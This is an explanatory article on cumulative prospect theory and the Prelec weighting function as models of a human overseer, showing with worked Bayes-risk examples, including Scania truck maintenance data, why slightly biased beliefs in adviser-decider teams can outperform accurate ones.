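# Cumulative prospect theory as a model of the human overseer in human-machine decisions

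## What are cumulative prospect theory and a near-optimal human-machine decision rule?

Cumulative prospect theory is a mathematical model of how people choose between options with uncertain outcomes. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published it in 1992 as a revision of their 1979 prospect theory. People who fit the model judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, feel losses more than gains of the same size, and give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Barberis (2013) reported in *Thirty Years of Prospect Theory in Economics* that most researchers still regarded prospect theory as the best account of how people weigh risks in the laboratory, although few applications to economics had won broad acceptance.

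Engineers have since used the theory to describe the human in a human-machine team. Seo, Raman and colleagues (2018), in *Beliefs in Decision-Making Cascades*, found that under some conditions such a team loses very little when the person's sense of probability is distorted. That result depends on what counts as a loss and on which distortion the person has, so both need exact definitions.

### A flagged truck

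In 2016, the Swedish truck maker Scania released maintenance records for a prediction contest. The records concern the system that supplies compressed air to the brakes and gears (UCI Machine Learning Repository, *APS Failure at Scania Trucks*, 2016). Of the 60,000 training examples, 1,000 involve a failed component in that system and the rest involve faults elsewhere. An unnecessary workshop check costs 10 units, while missing a faulty truck, which may then break down on the road, costs 500.

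Suppose a program trained on these records flags a truck, and a workshop manager who also has the driver's report decides whether to call the truck in. The program is the adviser, which decides first and passes a yes or a no to the manager. The manager is the final decider.

This arrangement is often called augmented intelligence. The American Medical Association (AMA), in *Augmented intelligence in medicine*, uses the term for AI that assists people, enhancing human intelligence rather than replacing it. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, defines it more narrowly on its reference page *Augmented Intelligence*, requiring that a human remain the final decision-maker. Seo and colleagues' mathematics also covers the reverse order, in which a human advises and a machine makes the final decision, and one of their aims is to find out which order works better.

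### Two errors and a threshold

The manager has two hypotheses, that the air system is sound (hypothesis 0) or that it is faulty (hypothesis 1). A Type I error, or false alarm, means choosing 1 when 0 is true, at cost c₁₀. A Type II error, or miss, means choosing 0 when 1 is true, at cost c₀₁. Correct decisions cost nothing. The true prior p₀ is the actual probability, before any evidence, that hypothesis 0 is true.

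The Bayes risk is the expected cost of wrong decisions:

R = c₁₀ · p₀ · P(false alarm when 0 is true) + c₀₁ · (1 − p₀) · P(miss when 1 is true)

For the trucks, p₀ is 59/60 if the share in the training data matches the true rate, which it may not, because experts selected the records. A manager who never calls a truck in then has a Bayes risk of 500/60, or 8.33 per truck. Calling in every truck costs 9.83. Evidence greatly lowers the cost. The winning program in the 2016 contest made 542 false alarms and 9 misses on 16,000 test examples, for a total cost of 9,920, or 0.62 per truck.

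How should a decider use the evidence? The rule with the lowest Bayes risk is a likelihood ratio test. The decider asks how probable this evidence would be if the truck were faulty, divides by how probable it would be if the truck were sound, and acts when the ratio exceeds

c₁₀ · p₀ / (c₀₁ · (1 − p₀))

With Scania's numbers, the threshold is (10 × 59) / (500 × 1) = 1.18, so the manager should call the truck in when the evidence is more than 1.18 times as probable under a fault as without one. This is the same as calling it in when the probability of a fault given the evidence exceeds 10/510, or about 2%. The threshold is close to 1 because the rarity of faults multiplies it by 59, while the higher cost of a miss divides it by 50. If both errors cost the same, the threshold would be 59.

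In most of the worked cases in Seo and colleagues, the evidence is a reading equal to 0 if hypothesis 0 is true or 1 if hypothesis 1 is true, plus a normally distributed error with mean zero. The variance of that error, σ², is the agent's noise, and less noise means more expertise. The likelihood ratio test then amounts to comparing the reading with a cut-off of ½ + σ² · ln(threshold). For the trucks, with σ² = 1, the cut-off is 0.67.

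All of this assumes that the decider knows p₀. In the model of Seo and colleagues, each agent instead uses a belief, q, which may be wrong. The agent applies the likelihood ratio test correctly, but with q as the prior. The Bayes risk still contains the true p₀, because an agent's belief does not change the actual fault rate.

### The yardstick for "near-optimal"

A team is near-optimal when its Bayes risk is only slightly above the lowest that the arrangement allows. In the arrangement Seo and colleagues use, the adviser passes on only a decision, not the evidence behind it, and each agent minimises the Bayes risk as it appears from that agent's own belief, without adjusting to help the other. Only the two beliefs can vary, so the team is compared with the lowest Bayes risk that any pair of beliefs produces.

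This is a lenient standard, as one of their examples shows. Take p₀ = 0.3, a cost of 1 for either error, and noise of 1 for both agents. The Bayes risk is then the probability of a wrong final decision, and the best pair of beliefs brings it to 0.2186. A single agent working alone with the correct prior would reach 0.253, by the formulas above. A single agent who could read both pieces of raw evidence would reach 0.204. A team that exactly meets the standard therefore errs about 1.5 percentage points more often than one that pools its evidence. "Near-optimal" in this literature means that the human's distorted probabilities add little further risk, even if a yes-or-no flag was a poor way for the machine to communicate.

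### Cumulative prospect theory, step by step

Minimising Bayes risk is a special case of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. In that theory, a person gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and multiplies it by the outcome's probability. They then add up the products for each option and pick the option with the highest sum. Each outcome's weight is proportional to its probability, so a 2% chance counts twice as much as a 1% chance.

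People do not choose as expected utility theory requires. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, notes that someone who prefers $100,000 for sure to a coin toss for $300,000 may well prefer a one-in-a-million chance of $300,000 to a two-in-a-million chance of $100,000. The smaller prize is twice as likely as the larger one in both choices, so under expected utility theory a person who prefers it in one must prefer it in the other. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, developed a model to describe the choices people actually make, and it departs from expected utility theory in several ways.

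**The reference point.** People evaluate outcomes as gains or losses relative to a neutral point, often the present state of affairs, rather than in terms of total wealth. The theory does not specify that point. Tversky and Kahneman leave it to an earlier phase of the choice, which they call framing, and they concede that no formal theory of framing exists. If the workshop manager's budget already covers a hundred inspections a month, the manager may not count an unnecessary one as a loss.

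**The value function.** Each gain or loss x then has a subjective value v(x). The curve flattens as amounts grow in either direction, so the step from $0 to $100 matters more than the step from $1,000 to $1,100. Tversky and Kahneman used a power function:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent 0.88 and the factor 2.25 are the medians across their participants.

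The loss aversion factor of 2.25 makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as an equal gain. Tversky and Kahneman found direct evidence of loss aversion when they asked people how large the prize in a 50-50 bet would have to be for them to risk losing $100. The median answer was $202.

**The weighting function.** People also replace the probability p with a weight w(p). Tversky and Kahneman fitted one curve for gains and another of the same form for losses:

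w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with median γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses

For gains, a 5% chance has a weight of 0.13, a 50% chance 0.42, and a 95% chance only 0.79. The weighting curve is steep near 0 and 1 and shallow in between. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this shape to diminishing sensitivity, which also flattens the value function. In their account, people notice a change in probability most when it makes an impossible outcome possible or a possible outcome certain.

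With the median parameters, the formulas reproduce the overall pattern of participants' valuations and come close to most of the amounts, but they underestimate the appeal of a long shot. A 5% chance of winning $100 has an expected value of $5. With the curved value function and undistorted probabilities, it is worth $3.32. The weighting function raises that to $9.98, but the median participant valued the chance at $14. The formulas are closer for a 5% chance of losing $100 (−$8.26, against an observed −$8) and a 95% chance of winning $100 ($77, against $78).

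These numbers come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose between gambles and sure amounts on a computer in three one-hour sessions. Each received $25 regardless of their choices. As the theory predicts, 22 of the 25 sought risk when a gain was unlikely or a loss was likely, and avoided it when a gain was likely or a loss was unlikely. But individual answers were noisy. When the same person valued the same gamble in two sessions, the answers correlated at only 0.55 on average. The medians describe a typical participant, not any particular overseer, and later experiments have produced other estimates.

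### Why the weights go to ranked outcomes

In the 1979 version of the theory, people transform the probability of each outcome separately, which leads to absurd results when there are many outcomes. For example, in a lottery with twenty equally likely prizes of $80, $81 and so on up to $99, each prize has a probability of 5% and, on the 1992 curve for gains, a weight of 0.13. The weights add up to 2.6, so the theory values the lottery at more than $100 in cash, although every prize is smaller than that. This violates stochastic dominance, the principle that nobody should prefer an option that is worse however things turn out. The 1979 theory could avoid the violation only with added assumptions, such as that people discard obviously inferior options before evaluating the rest.

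The 1992 version cures the problem with an idea that the economist John Quiggin had proposed in 1982. First rank the outcomes. The decision weight of a gain is then the weight of the chance of doing at least that well, minus the weight of the chance of doing strictly better:

decision weight of xᵢ = w(probability of xᵢ or more) − w(probability of more than xᵢ)

For losses, the same calculation starts from the worst outcome and works upwards. In the twenty-prize lottery, the subtractions cancel in a chain, so the weights add up to exactly 1 and the lottery can never be worth more than its top prize. But the weights are far from equal. The best prize, $99, has a weight of 0.13, and the worst, $80, has 0.21. A prize in the middle, such as $90, has a weight of about 0.025, half its probability. So in the cumulative theory, people overweight unlikely outcomes only when they are extreme.

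Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the method with a die. If the roll is even, the player receives that many dollars, and if it is odd, the player pays that many. The expected value is a gain of 50 cents. For sums this small, utility is close to proportional to money, so a person who follows expected utility theory accepts the gamble. The following calculation applies cumulative prospect theory with the median parameters of 1992.

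| Outcome | Probability | Decision weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +$6 | 0.167 | 0.239 | 4.84 | 1.16 |
| +$4 | 0.167 | 0.097 | 3.39 | 0.33 |
| +$2 | 0.167 | 0.085 | 1.84 | 0.16 |
| −$1 | 0.167 | 0.105 | −2.25 | −0.24 |
| −$3 | 0.167 | 0.119 | −5.92 | −0.70 |
| −$5 | 0.167 | 0.231 | −9.27 | −2.14 |

The total is about −1.4, so a person who fits the theory refuses the game, mainly because of loss aversion. The weights alone would not lead to refusal, since those of the +$6 and the −$5 are almost the same. The same reversal can occur with other bets. In *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) compare a 95% chance of €20 with a riskier bet that has a higher expected value (€23.30 against €19), and a person who fits the theory chooses the safer bet.

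### The Prelec function

Seo and colleagues take only one part of this apparatus, the weighting function, and they use a different formula for it. The Prelec function is

w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α)

where α and β are positive numbers. Prelec did not choose the formula for its fit alone. He derived it from a condition on preferences that he called compound invariance. Roughly, if someone's choices break the two-to-one rule in the way described above, they should go on breaking it in the same pattern when winning takes two or three successes in a row instead of one. Aydogan, Bleichrodt and Gao (2016), in *An experimental test of reduction invariance*, tested a closely related condition that also leads to Prelec's formula, and their data supported it. The formula does well on fit too. Stott (2006), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie*, compared 256 combinations of value function,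 weighting function and choice rule on experimental data, and the best of them included a Prelec curve.

The parameter α sets the curvature. At α = 1 and β = 1, the curve is a straight line, as in expected utility theory. When α is below 1, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, and the effect grows as α falls. Seo and colleagues call this pattern open-minded, because people give the less likely hypothesis more weight than its probability warrants. When α is above 1, people do the reverse, which Seo and colleagues call closed-minded.

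The parameter β sets the height, and a larger β lowers the whole curve. With α it also determines the fixed point, the one probability strictly between 0 and 1 that people weight correctly:

p* = exp(−β^(1/(1−α)))

When β = 1, the fixed point is 1/e, or about 0.37, for any α. This is close to the value of about one third that Prelec reports from earlier experiments.

| Curve | w(0.05) | w(0.5) | w(0.95) | Fixed point |
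|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prelec, α = 0.65, β = 1 | 0.130 | 0.455 | 0.865 | 0.37 |
| Prelec, α = 0.65, β = 1.2 | 0.086 | 0.388 | 0.840 | 0.19 |
| Prelec, α = 0.65, β = 0.8 | 0.195 | 0.532 | 0.890 | 0.59 |
| Prelec, α = 1.5, β = 1 | 0.006 | 0.562 | 0.988 | 0.37 |
| Tversky and Kahneman, gains | 0.132 | 0.421 | 0.793 | 0.34 |

The formulas are less reliable for probabilities near 0 and 1. Tversky and Kahneman consider theirs reliable only between 0.05 and 0.95, and warn that people sometimes greatly overweight a very small probability and sometimes ignore it. A fault rate of one in sixty, or about 0.017, is below that range.

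With that caution, we can apply the Prelec function to the truck example. Seo and colleagues define the person's belief as q = w(p₀). For α = 0.65 and β = 1, a true prior of 0.983 that the truck is sound becomes a belief of 0.932. The manager acts as if one truck in fifteen were faulty instead of one in sixty, and the threshold falls from 1.18 to 0.27. As a result, the manager calls in trucks even when the evidence favours their being sound.

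This step departs from the original theory. For Tversky and Kahneman, a decision weight measures how much an outcome counts in a choice, and a person can know that a chance is 5% and still choose as if it were 13%. Seo and colleagues turn the weight into a belief about the prior, which the person then updates on the evidence without further distortion. The order matters because a manager who updated correctly and distorted only the final probabilities, with the same curve and with costs at face value, would act at a likelihood ratio of about 0.02. In practice, that manager would call in nearly every truck.

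## How does a decision pass from machine to human, and why are accurate beliefs not the best ones?

When a program flags a truck, the workshop manager learns that the maintenance records pointed to a fault, but not how strongly. A flag's value as evidence depends on how readily the program raises one, which depends on the prior it uses. Seo and colleagues analysed this dependence and found that, in general, the team's Bayes risk is lowest when neither agent believes the true prior, a result they describe as counterintuitive.

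The core of the result dates from *Social Teaching* (2012), in which Rhim and Goyal derived it for agents with equal noise. They presented it at an information theory conference in 2013 and later joined Seo, Raman and Varshney in extending it. The original agents were people, and one motivation was a study in which jurors judged defendants who wore glasses to be more intelligent and found them guilty less often. Since glasses are not evidence about a crime, Rhim and Goyal treat them as shifting a juror's prior.

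### Two agents and one bit

The adviser and the final decider each receive a private reading with a normally distributed error, whose variance is σ₁² for the adviser and σ₂² for the final decider. The adviser uses a belief q₁ to turn its reading into a 0 or a 1, which it passes on. The final decider uses that bit, their own reading and a belief q₂ to make the only choice that has consequences.

The model assumes that the adviser minimises only its own perceived Bayes risk, as if nobody decided after it. It also assumes that the two errors are independent given the true hypothesis. In *Decentralized Detection*, an overview of the engineering theory of such teams, Tsitsiklis calls this condition fairly restrictive but notes that much less progress is possible without it. In the workshop, this assumption would fail if the maintenance records and the driver's report both depended on the same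 faulty gauge.

The decisive assumption is that the final decider knows neither the adviser's belief nor its noise, and takes both to be the same as their own. A manager who thinks one truck in fifteen is faulty interprets every flag as if that were also the program's belief, and a manager with excellent evidence supposes that the program's evidence is just as good. This may be natural between two jurors, but it is less so with a machine, because a manufacturer can measure its error rates and print them in the manual. Part of the result changes if the final decider knows those rates.

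### From a reading to a cut-off

For a reading y with normal error of variance σ², the probability density under hypothesis 1 divided by the density under hypothesis 0 simplifies to

exp((2y − 1) / (2σ²))

Setting this ratio equal to the threshold of the likelihood ratio test and solving for y gives the cut-off used for the trucks, with the belief q in place of the true prior:

λ(q) = ½ + σ² · ln(c₁₀q / (c₀₁(1 − q)))

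With equal costs and a belief of one half, the cut-off is ½, midway between the two values the reading would have without noise. A stronger belief in hypothesis 0 raises the cut-off, so the agent needs a higher reading before choosing 1. Noise multiplies the effect of the belief, because a noisy reading is weak evidence.

The cut-off determines how often the adviser errs. Write F₁ for its probability of a false alarm when 0 is true and M₁ for its probability of a miss when 1 is true. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, then

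F₁ = 1 − Φ(λ₁/σ₁) and M₁ = Φ((λ₁ − 1)/σ₁)

where λ₁ is the adviser's cut-off, calculated from q₁ and σ₁.

### How the final decider interprets the advice

To use the advice properly, the final decider would need F₁ and M₁. In the model they substitute F̂ and M̂, the error rates the adviser would have with the final decider's belief q₂ and noise σ₂. They then update their belief by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of hypothesis 0 by the strength of the advice:

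after a 0: new odds = q₂/(1 − q₂) × (1 − F̂)/M̂

after a 1: new odds = q₂/(1 − q₂) × F̂/(1 − M̂)

Each updated belief goes into the cut-off formula, so the final decider has one cut-off after a 0 and another after a 1. The adviser's belief q₁ affects how often a 1 arrives, but it isn't used in this calculation, so it doesn't change how the final decider interprets the 1.

Seo and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that advice always moves the final decider towards the option advised, so the cut-off is lower after the adviser sends a 1 than after a 0. A reading above both cut-offs leads to a final 1 whatever the adviser sent, and a reading below both leads to a final 0. The advice changes the outcome only when the final decider's reading falls between the two. Because a normal error can be arbitrarily large, a reading can always fall outside them. This rules out the herding found in other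 models of sequential choice, where agents can come to ignore their own evidence and copy their predecessors.

Theorem 1 extends the update to chains of any length. Each agent updates on the earlier decisions in order, treating each as made by someone who had seen the ones before it. This gives the latest decision the most influence, because an agent who goes against a predecessor must have seen strong evidence. Suppose three agents all start with a belief of 0.3 in hypothesis 0, with noise of 1 and equal costs. The third agent's belief becomes 0.35 if the first chooses 0 and the second 1, but 0.62 if the first chooses 1 and the second 0.

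### What the adviser's errors cost the team

Let F₂(0) and F₂(1) be the final decider's probabilities of a false alarm after receiving a 0 and after receiving a 1, and let M₂(0) and M₂(1) be the corresponding probabilities of a miss. The team's Bayes risk is

R = c₁₀p₀ · [(1 − F₁)F₂(0) + F₁F₂(1)] + c₀₁(1 − p₀) · [M₁M₂(0) + (1 − M₁)M₂(1)]

One might expect R to be smallest when q₁ = q₂ = p₀. The adviser then makes the best decisions it can. At equal noise, the final decider also interprets them correctly, because it assumes that both agents have the same belief, and in this case they do.

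Regrouping the terms shows why this is wrong:

R = (risk if the adviser never erred) + c₁₀p₀ · F₁ · [F₂(1) − F₂(0)] + c₀₁(1 − p₀) · M₁ · [M₂(0) − M₂(1)]

The last two terms look like the Bayes risk of the adviser alone, except that a bracket now scales down each cost. A false alarm by the adviser harms the team only if it turns a correct final decision into a false alarm, which happens with probability F₂(1) − F₂(0). For a miss, the corresponding probability is M₂(0) − M₂(1). An adviser that served the team would use these reduced costs in its likelihood ratio test. But the adviser in the model uses the full costs, so the only way to move its cut-off to the right place is to give it a different belief. That is the content of Theorem 4, which Seo and colleagues derive by setting the derivative of R to zero. The adviser's best belief q₁* satisfies

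q₁*/(1 − q₁*) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × [F₂(1) − F₂(0)] / [M₂(0) − M₂(1)]

The adviser's best belief equals the true prior if the two brackets are equal, and differs from it otherwise. The right-hand side depends on the final decider's belief but not on the adviser's, so a designer who knew a person's q₂, both noise levels and the true prior could directly calculate the best adviser's belief for that person. The condition also holds for other kinds of noise, provided a higher reading always favours hypothesis 1 more strongly.

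Engineers who design sensor networks had long known that a sensor's message can help the network reach a good final decision even if it would be a bad decision on its own. Tsitsiklis warns against treating such messages as tentative decisions, because the ones that minimise the final error "may be very poor when viewed as local decisions". That theory assumes a designer who chooses every agent's rule to benefit the whole network. Rhim and Goyal showed that in a team where each member is concerned only with their own decision, a wrong belief can partly substitute for the designer.

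### The published example in numbers

Both papers illustrate the result with the case used above to explain "near-optimal", in which the true prior is 0.3 and all noise levels and error costs equal 1. The table shows the calculation from the adviser's cut-off to the team's risk, first with accurate beliefs and then with the best pair of beliefs, 0.38 for the adviser and 0.23 for the final decider. The two team risks are the published values, and the intermediate steps follow from the formulas above.

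| Step | Both beliefs 0.30 | Adviser 0.38, final decider 0.23 |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser's cut-off | −0.347 | 0.010 |
| Adviser's false alarms, F₁ | 0.636 | 0.496 |
| Adviser's misses, M₁ | 0.089 | 0.161 |
| False alarms the final decider supposes, F̂ | 0.636 | 0.761 |
| Misses the final decider supposes, M̂ | 0.089 | 0.044 |
| Final decider's belief after a 0 | 0.637 | 0.620 |
| Final decider's belief after a 1 | 0.230 | 0.192 |
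| Cut-off after a 0 | 1.062 | 0.990 |
| Cut-off after a 1 | −0.707 | −0.937 |
| False alarms after a 0, F₂(0) | 0.144 | 0.161 |
| False alarms after a 1, F₂(1) | 0.760 | 0.826 |
| Misses after a 0, M₂(0) | 0.525 | 0.496 |
| Misses after a 1, M₂(1) | 0.044 | 0.026 |
| Team's false alarms when 0 is true | 0.536 | 0.491 |
| Team's misses when 1 is true | 0.087 | 0.102 |
| **Team's Bayes risk** | **0.2214** | **0.2186** |

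The second column satisfies Theorem 4. The brackets are 0.826 − 0.161 = 0.665 and 0.496 − 0.026 = 0.470, and their ratio is 1.41. Multiplying this ratio by the true odds of 3/7 gives odds of 0.61, which correspond to a belief of 0.38.

The adviser's Bayes risk on its own decisions rises from 0.253 to 0.262, but the team's risk falls. The team commits more misses, but the false alarms it avoids slightly outweigh the extra misses, so it makes about three fewer wrong decisions in every thousand. Accurate beliefs are therefore not optimal, although a team that has them loses little in this example.

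The gain also depends on how the two beliefs are paired. The same formulas give the risk for other pairs. If the final decider keeps the accurate belief and only the adviser changes, the adviser's best belief is 0.35, which lowers the risk to 0.2194 and achieves most of the improvement. If only the final decider changes, to 0.23, the risk is 0.2228, higher than with two accurate beliefs. If the agents swap the best pair, so that the adviser has 0.23 and the final decider 0.38, the risk is higher still, at 0.2285.

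### Why the best adviser is open-minded

In the example, the best adviser overweights hypothesis 0, the less likely one, because advice matters more often when that hypothesis is true. Advice matters only when the final decider's reading falls within a band, which runs from −0.71 to 1.06 if beliefs are accurate. The band's midpoint, 0.18, is much closer to 0, where readings centre when hypothesis 0 is true, than to 1, where they centre when hypothesis 1 is true. So the final decider's reading falls in the band 62% of the time when hypothesis 0 is true, but only 48% of the time when hypothesis 1 is true.

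A final decider who already leans towards the likelier hypothesis depends on the adviser more when that hypothesis is false. The adviser's false alarms then reach the final decision more often than its misses. The adviser should therefore send fewer 1s than its own accuracy would justify, and it does so if it believes that hypothesis 0 is more probable than it really is.

Whether the band always lies on this side depends on which of two opposing effects is stronger. A final decider who leans towards hypothesis 1 has lower cut-offs, which shifts the whole band down. But the decider also assumes that the adviser leans the same way, and so treats a 0 from the adviser as a surprise and gives it great weight. In the example, a 0 multiplies the odds of hypothesis 0 by 4.1, while a 1 divides them by only 1.4. This raises the upper cut-off more than it reduces the lower one, which moves the midpoint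 back up. Rhim and Goyal needed the first effect to be stronger but could not prove it, so they stated the inequality as a conjecture and supported it with plots for two cases. Seo and colleagues proved it as part of their Theorem 5, using a known property of the normal distribution.

The theorem compares beliefs with a balance point, c₀₁/(c₀₁ + c₁₀). When an agent's belief equals this value, the prior and costs cancel, so the likelihood ratio threshold is 1 and only the evidence counts. For any noise levels, the adviser's best belief is above the true prior when the final decider's best belief is below the balance point, and below the true prior when the final decider's best belief is above the balance point. The two best beliefs and the true prior coincide only if the true prior equals the balance point or there is no uncertainty.

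In the curves Seo and colleagues computed, the final decider's best belief is on the same side of the balance point as the true prior when noise is equal. The best adviser then overweights small priors and underweights large ones, which is the open-minded pattern.

When costs are equal, the balance point is ½ and "open-minded" has its everyday meaning of taking the unlikely hypothesis seriously, but that meaning does not quite fit when costs are unequal. Rhim and Goyal also computed a case in which a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm. The balance point is then 0.75, so at a true prior of 0.6 the best adviser leans further towards hypothesis 0, even though it is already the more likely one. For the trucks, the balance point is 500/510, or 0.980, and the true prior is 0.983. If the program and the manager had equal noise, the program's best belief would lie between those two numbers,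 and the workshop would gain almost nothing by biasing it.

Rhim and Goyal explain this more intuitively as the difference between being informative and being right. An adviser with an extreme belief sends messages that reflect the belief more than the evidence. Suppose the true prior is 0.05, with noise of 1 and equal costs. An accurate adviser would send a 0 only about once in 1,600 cases. It would usually be right, but the final decider would almost never learn anything new from it. An adviser with a less extreme belief makes more errors but reveals more of what it has seen.

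### Why the best final decider is closed-minded

An open-minded adviser creates a problem for the final decider, who does not know that it is open-minded. In the example, the adviser with a belief of 0.38 sends a 0 fairly readily. A final decider with the accurate belief of 0.3 assumes that the adviser needed stronger evidence to send a 0 than it did, and so gives a 0 too much weight and a 1 too little. Both mistakes push the decider towards hypothesis 0.

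Someone who knew the adviser's actual error rates and the true prior would have a belief in hypothesis 0 of 0.573 after a 0 from the adviser and 0.202 after a 1. A final decider who starts from a belief of 0.3 arrives at 0.637 and 0.230, which are both too high. One who starts from 0.23 arrives at 0.620 and 0.192, which are still wrong but closer. The final decider has to underweight the unlikely hypothesis to make up for an adviser who overweights it. Rhim and Goyal describe the last agent's bias as compensation for the biases of the earlier agents. In their computations for three agents, the first two should be open-minded and only the last closed-minded.

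The two distortions therefore have different causes. The final decider should be closed-minded only to compensate for mistaking the adviser for a copy of themselves. If they instead know the adviser's error rates, their best belief is the true prior, because a likelihood ratio test with correct inputs has the lowest possible risk. The adviser should still be open-minded, and in the example even more so, with a belief of about 0.42. The team's risk is then 0.2174, lower than any pair of beliefs can achieve in the original model.

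The pattern also depends on the assumption that the adviser and the final decider are equally noisy. It changes little when the adviser is somewhat less noisy, but it can change when the final decider is much less noisy.

### Sequences and votes

In other models too, good individual decisions can hide information from the people who rely on them. Huang, Xia and Kong (2026), in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, consider experts who advise on whether to buy a stock. In their opening example, an expert sees one of two signals, and the expected payoff from buying is −0.2 after the milder signal and −1 after the worse one. A perfectly rational expert always advises selling, so the advice does not reveal which signal the expert saw. A less rational expert sometimes advises buying. By their formula, this happens 27% of the time after the milder signal and less than 1% of the time after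 the worse one.

The rational expert alone earns 0.50 on average, and the other earns 0.43. But when someone combines the advice of several experts in the best possible way, the rational group still earns 0.50 and the other group earns 0.51. Huang and colleagues prove that full rationality is best for a single expert, but that for every group of two or more, some irrationality does better in some situations. The randomness acts much like the open-minded belief because it makes the expert less accurate but lets weak evidence influence the advice. The gain is small, as in the two-agent example.

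*The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (2023) concerns agents who interpret their own evidence correctly but underestimate the quality of their predecessors' evidence. They give earlier decisions too little weight, so they rely more on their own evidence. Mild condescension improves the outcome, but strong condescension worsens it, and so does overrating one's predecessors. This again suggests that a distortion helps only if it is mild and in the right direction.

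By contrast, *Distributed Hypothesis Testing with Social Learning and Symmetric Fusion* (Rhim and Goyal, 2014) studies teams in which every decision counts as one vote and all members minimise the risk of the joint decision. If the members have equally good evidence, seeing earlier votes does not help them. For example, if there are two voters and a single 1 makes the team's decision 1, the second vote matters only if the first was a 0, so the second voter can assume a 0 without looking. Seeing earlier votes can help when some members have noisier evidence than others, unless the rule demands unanimity.

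*Aggregation and influence in teams of imperfect decision makers*, Rhim's 2014 doctoral thesis at MIT, finds that wrong beliefs always raise a team's risk when its members vote without seeing earlier votes. These voters already choose their cut-offs for the team's benefit, so there is no conflict between being right and being useful that a wrong belief could correct. Rhim also ran experiments with people in situations where the best strategy was to ignore earlier votes. The results suggested that ballots should be secret when voters have equally good information.

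## When does a human with distorted probabilities cost the team almost nothing?

A designer can give a machine whatever belief works best, but in the model a person's belief is fixed at w(p₀), the true prior passed through that person's Prelec curve. A person can therefore fill a place in the team without making its decisions much worse only if their curve is close to the best belief for that place at every prior. Seo, Raman and Varshney tested whether any Prelec curve meets this condition in *Probability Reweighting in Social Learning*, and repeated the test in a longer paper with Rhim and Goyal.

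### Fitting the curve

For each true prior between 0 and 1, Seo and colleagues computed the pair of beliefs with the lowest Bayes risk. This gives two curves, one for the adviser and one for the final decider. For each curve, they then looked for the α and β that minimise its largest vertical gap from the Prelec curve, which is called a minimax fit.

They also required the Prelec curve to cross the diagonal at the balance point, where the best beliefs equal the true prior. With equal costs, the balance point is ½, and the formula for the fixed point then gives

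β = (ln 2)^(1−α)

so only α is free. (With unequal costs, a reader should take the balance point from Theorem 5, because the formula printed with the fitting method has the two costs swapped.) Finally, they put the fitted beliefs into the risk formula and recorded the largest increase in risk at any prior.

The main case has equal costs and a slightly better-informed adviser, whose noise is 0.8 compared with the final decider's 1. The published values of β are 0.91 for the adviser and 1.15 for the final decider, or α of about 0.74 and 1.38. These values make the adviser open-minded and the final decider closed-minded. The pattern is the same as with equal noise because the final decider doesn't know that the adviser is better informed.

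No Prelec curve fits the best beliefs perfectly. With equal costs, the two hypotheses are interchangeable, so the best belief at a prior of 0.9 must be 1 minus the best belief at 0.1. A Prelec curve lacks this symmetry. The adviser's fitted curve turns 0.1 into 0.18, but it turns 0.9 into 0.84 instead of the 0.82 that symmetry requires.

### The cost in the two-agent team

Even so, Seo and colleagues report that the largest extra risk from using both fitted curves is about 0.0009. If both agents instead have accurate beliefs, it is about 0.0039. By the risk formula, the team's total risk peaks at about 0.247, at a prior of ½. The two extra risks are about 0.4% and 1.6% of that peak. Both kinds of belief are exactly right at ½, so the largest extra risks occur at other priors, where the total risk is lower and they are a somewhat larger share of it.

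The following table applies the formulas to the same team at a prior of 0.3.

| Beliefs | Adviser | Final decider | Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best pair | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.2092 |
| Both on the fitted Prelec curves | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.2097 |
| Final decider on the fitted curve, adviser adjusted to suit | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.2092 |
| Both accurate | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.2126 |

In 10,000 decisions, the team with fitted curves makes about 5 more errors than the best pair, and the team with accurate beliefs makes about 34 more.

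The third row is the most relevant to a human-machine team, because only one of the agents is human. If the person decides last and has the fitted curve, the designer can calculate the machine's best belief from the condition in Theorem 4, which leaves a loss of less than 0.0001. Almost all of the loss in the second row comes from requiring the adviser to follow a Prelec curve too, a constraint that doesn't apply to a machine.

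The losses are small partly because the risk is flat near its minimum. At the best pair of beliefs, a small change in either one has no first-order effect on the risk, so the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. A curve that is off by 0.02 or 0.03 therefore adds little risk. But the fit fails when the adviser is much noisier than the final decider.

### People advise and a machine decides

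In the workshop, two mechanics might each inspect a truck and record a yes or a no, and a program with its own evidence then makes the decision. Seo, Raman and Varshney analyse this star arrangement in *Decision Making in Star Networks with Incorrect Beliefs*. They also mention crowdworkers who label data and customers whose purchases feed a recommendation algorithm. The advisers work separately, without seeing each other's votes, and each votes for the hypothesis that minimises the Bayes risk as they perceive it. The final decider combines the votes with its own reading.

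The final decider again assumes that everyone shares its belief. Seo and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a single yes-or-no vote reveals very little about the voter's belief, and that a system with anonymous advisers may never collect enough votes from one person to learn more. The assumption is less natural for a company that keeps records of its mechanics' errors.

The condition for an adviser's best belief has the same form as in the two-agent case, except that the changes in the final decider's false alarms and misses are averaged over the other advisers' possible votes. Accurate beliefs are again not optimal in general.

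With two advisers, a prior of 0.3, noise of 1 and equal costs, the best beliefs are 0.396 for the people and 0.737 for the machine. The first three risks in the next table are published, and the last two follow from the same formulas.

| People's belief | Machine's belief | Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.1976 |
| 0.396 | 0.737 | 0.1918 |
| 0.300 | 0.737 | 0.2039 |
| 0.396 | 0.300 | 0.2015 |
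| 0.396 | True prior, with the people's actual error rates | 0.1914 |

The best pair makes about six fewer errors per thousand decisions than the accurate team, but changing only one side's belief raises the risk. Open-minded people working with an accurate machine face a higher risk than a team in which everyone is accurate, so a designer who corrects only the machine's prior can make the team worse.

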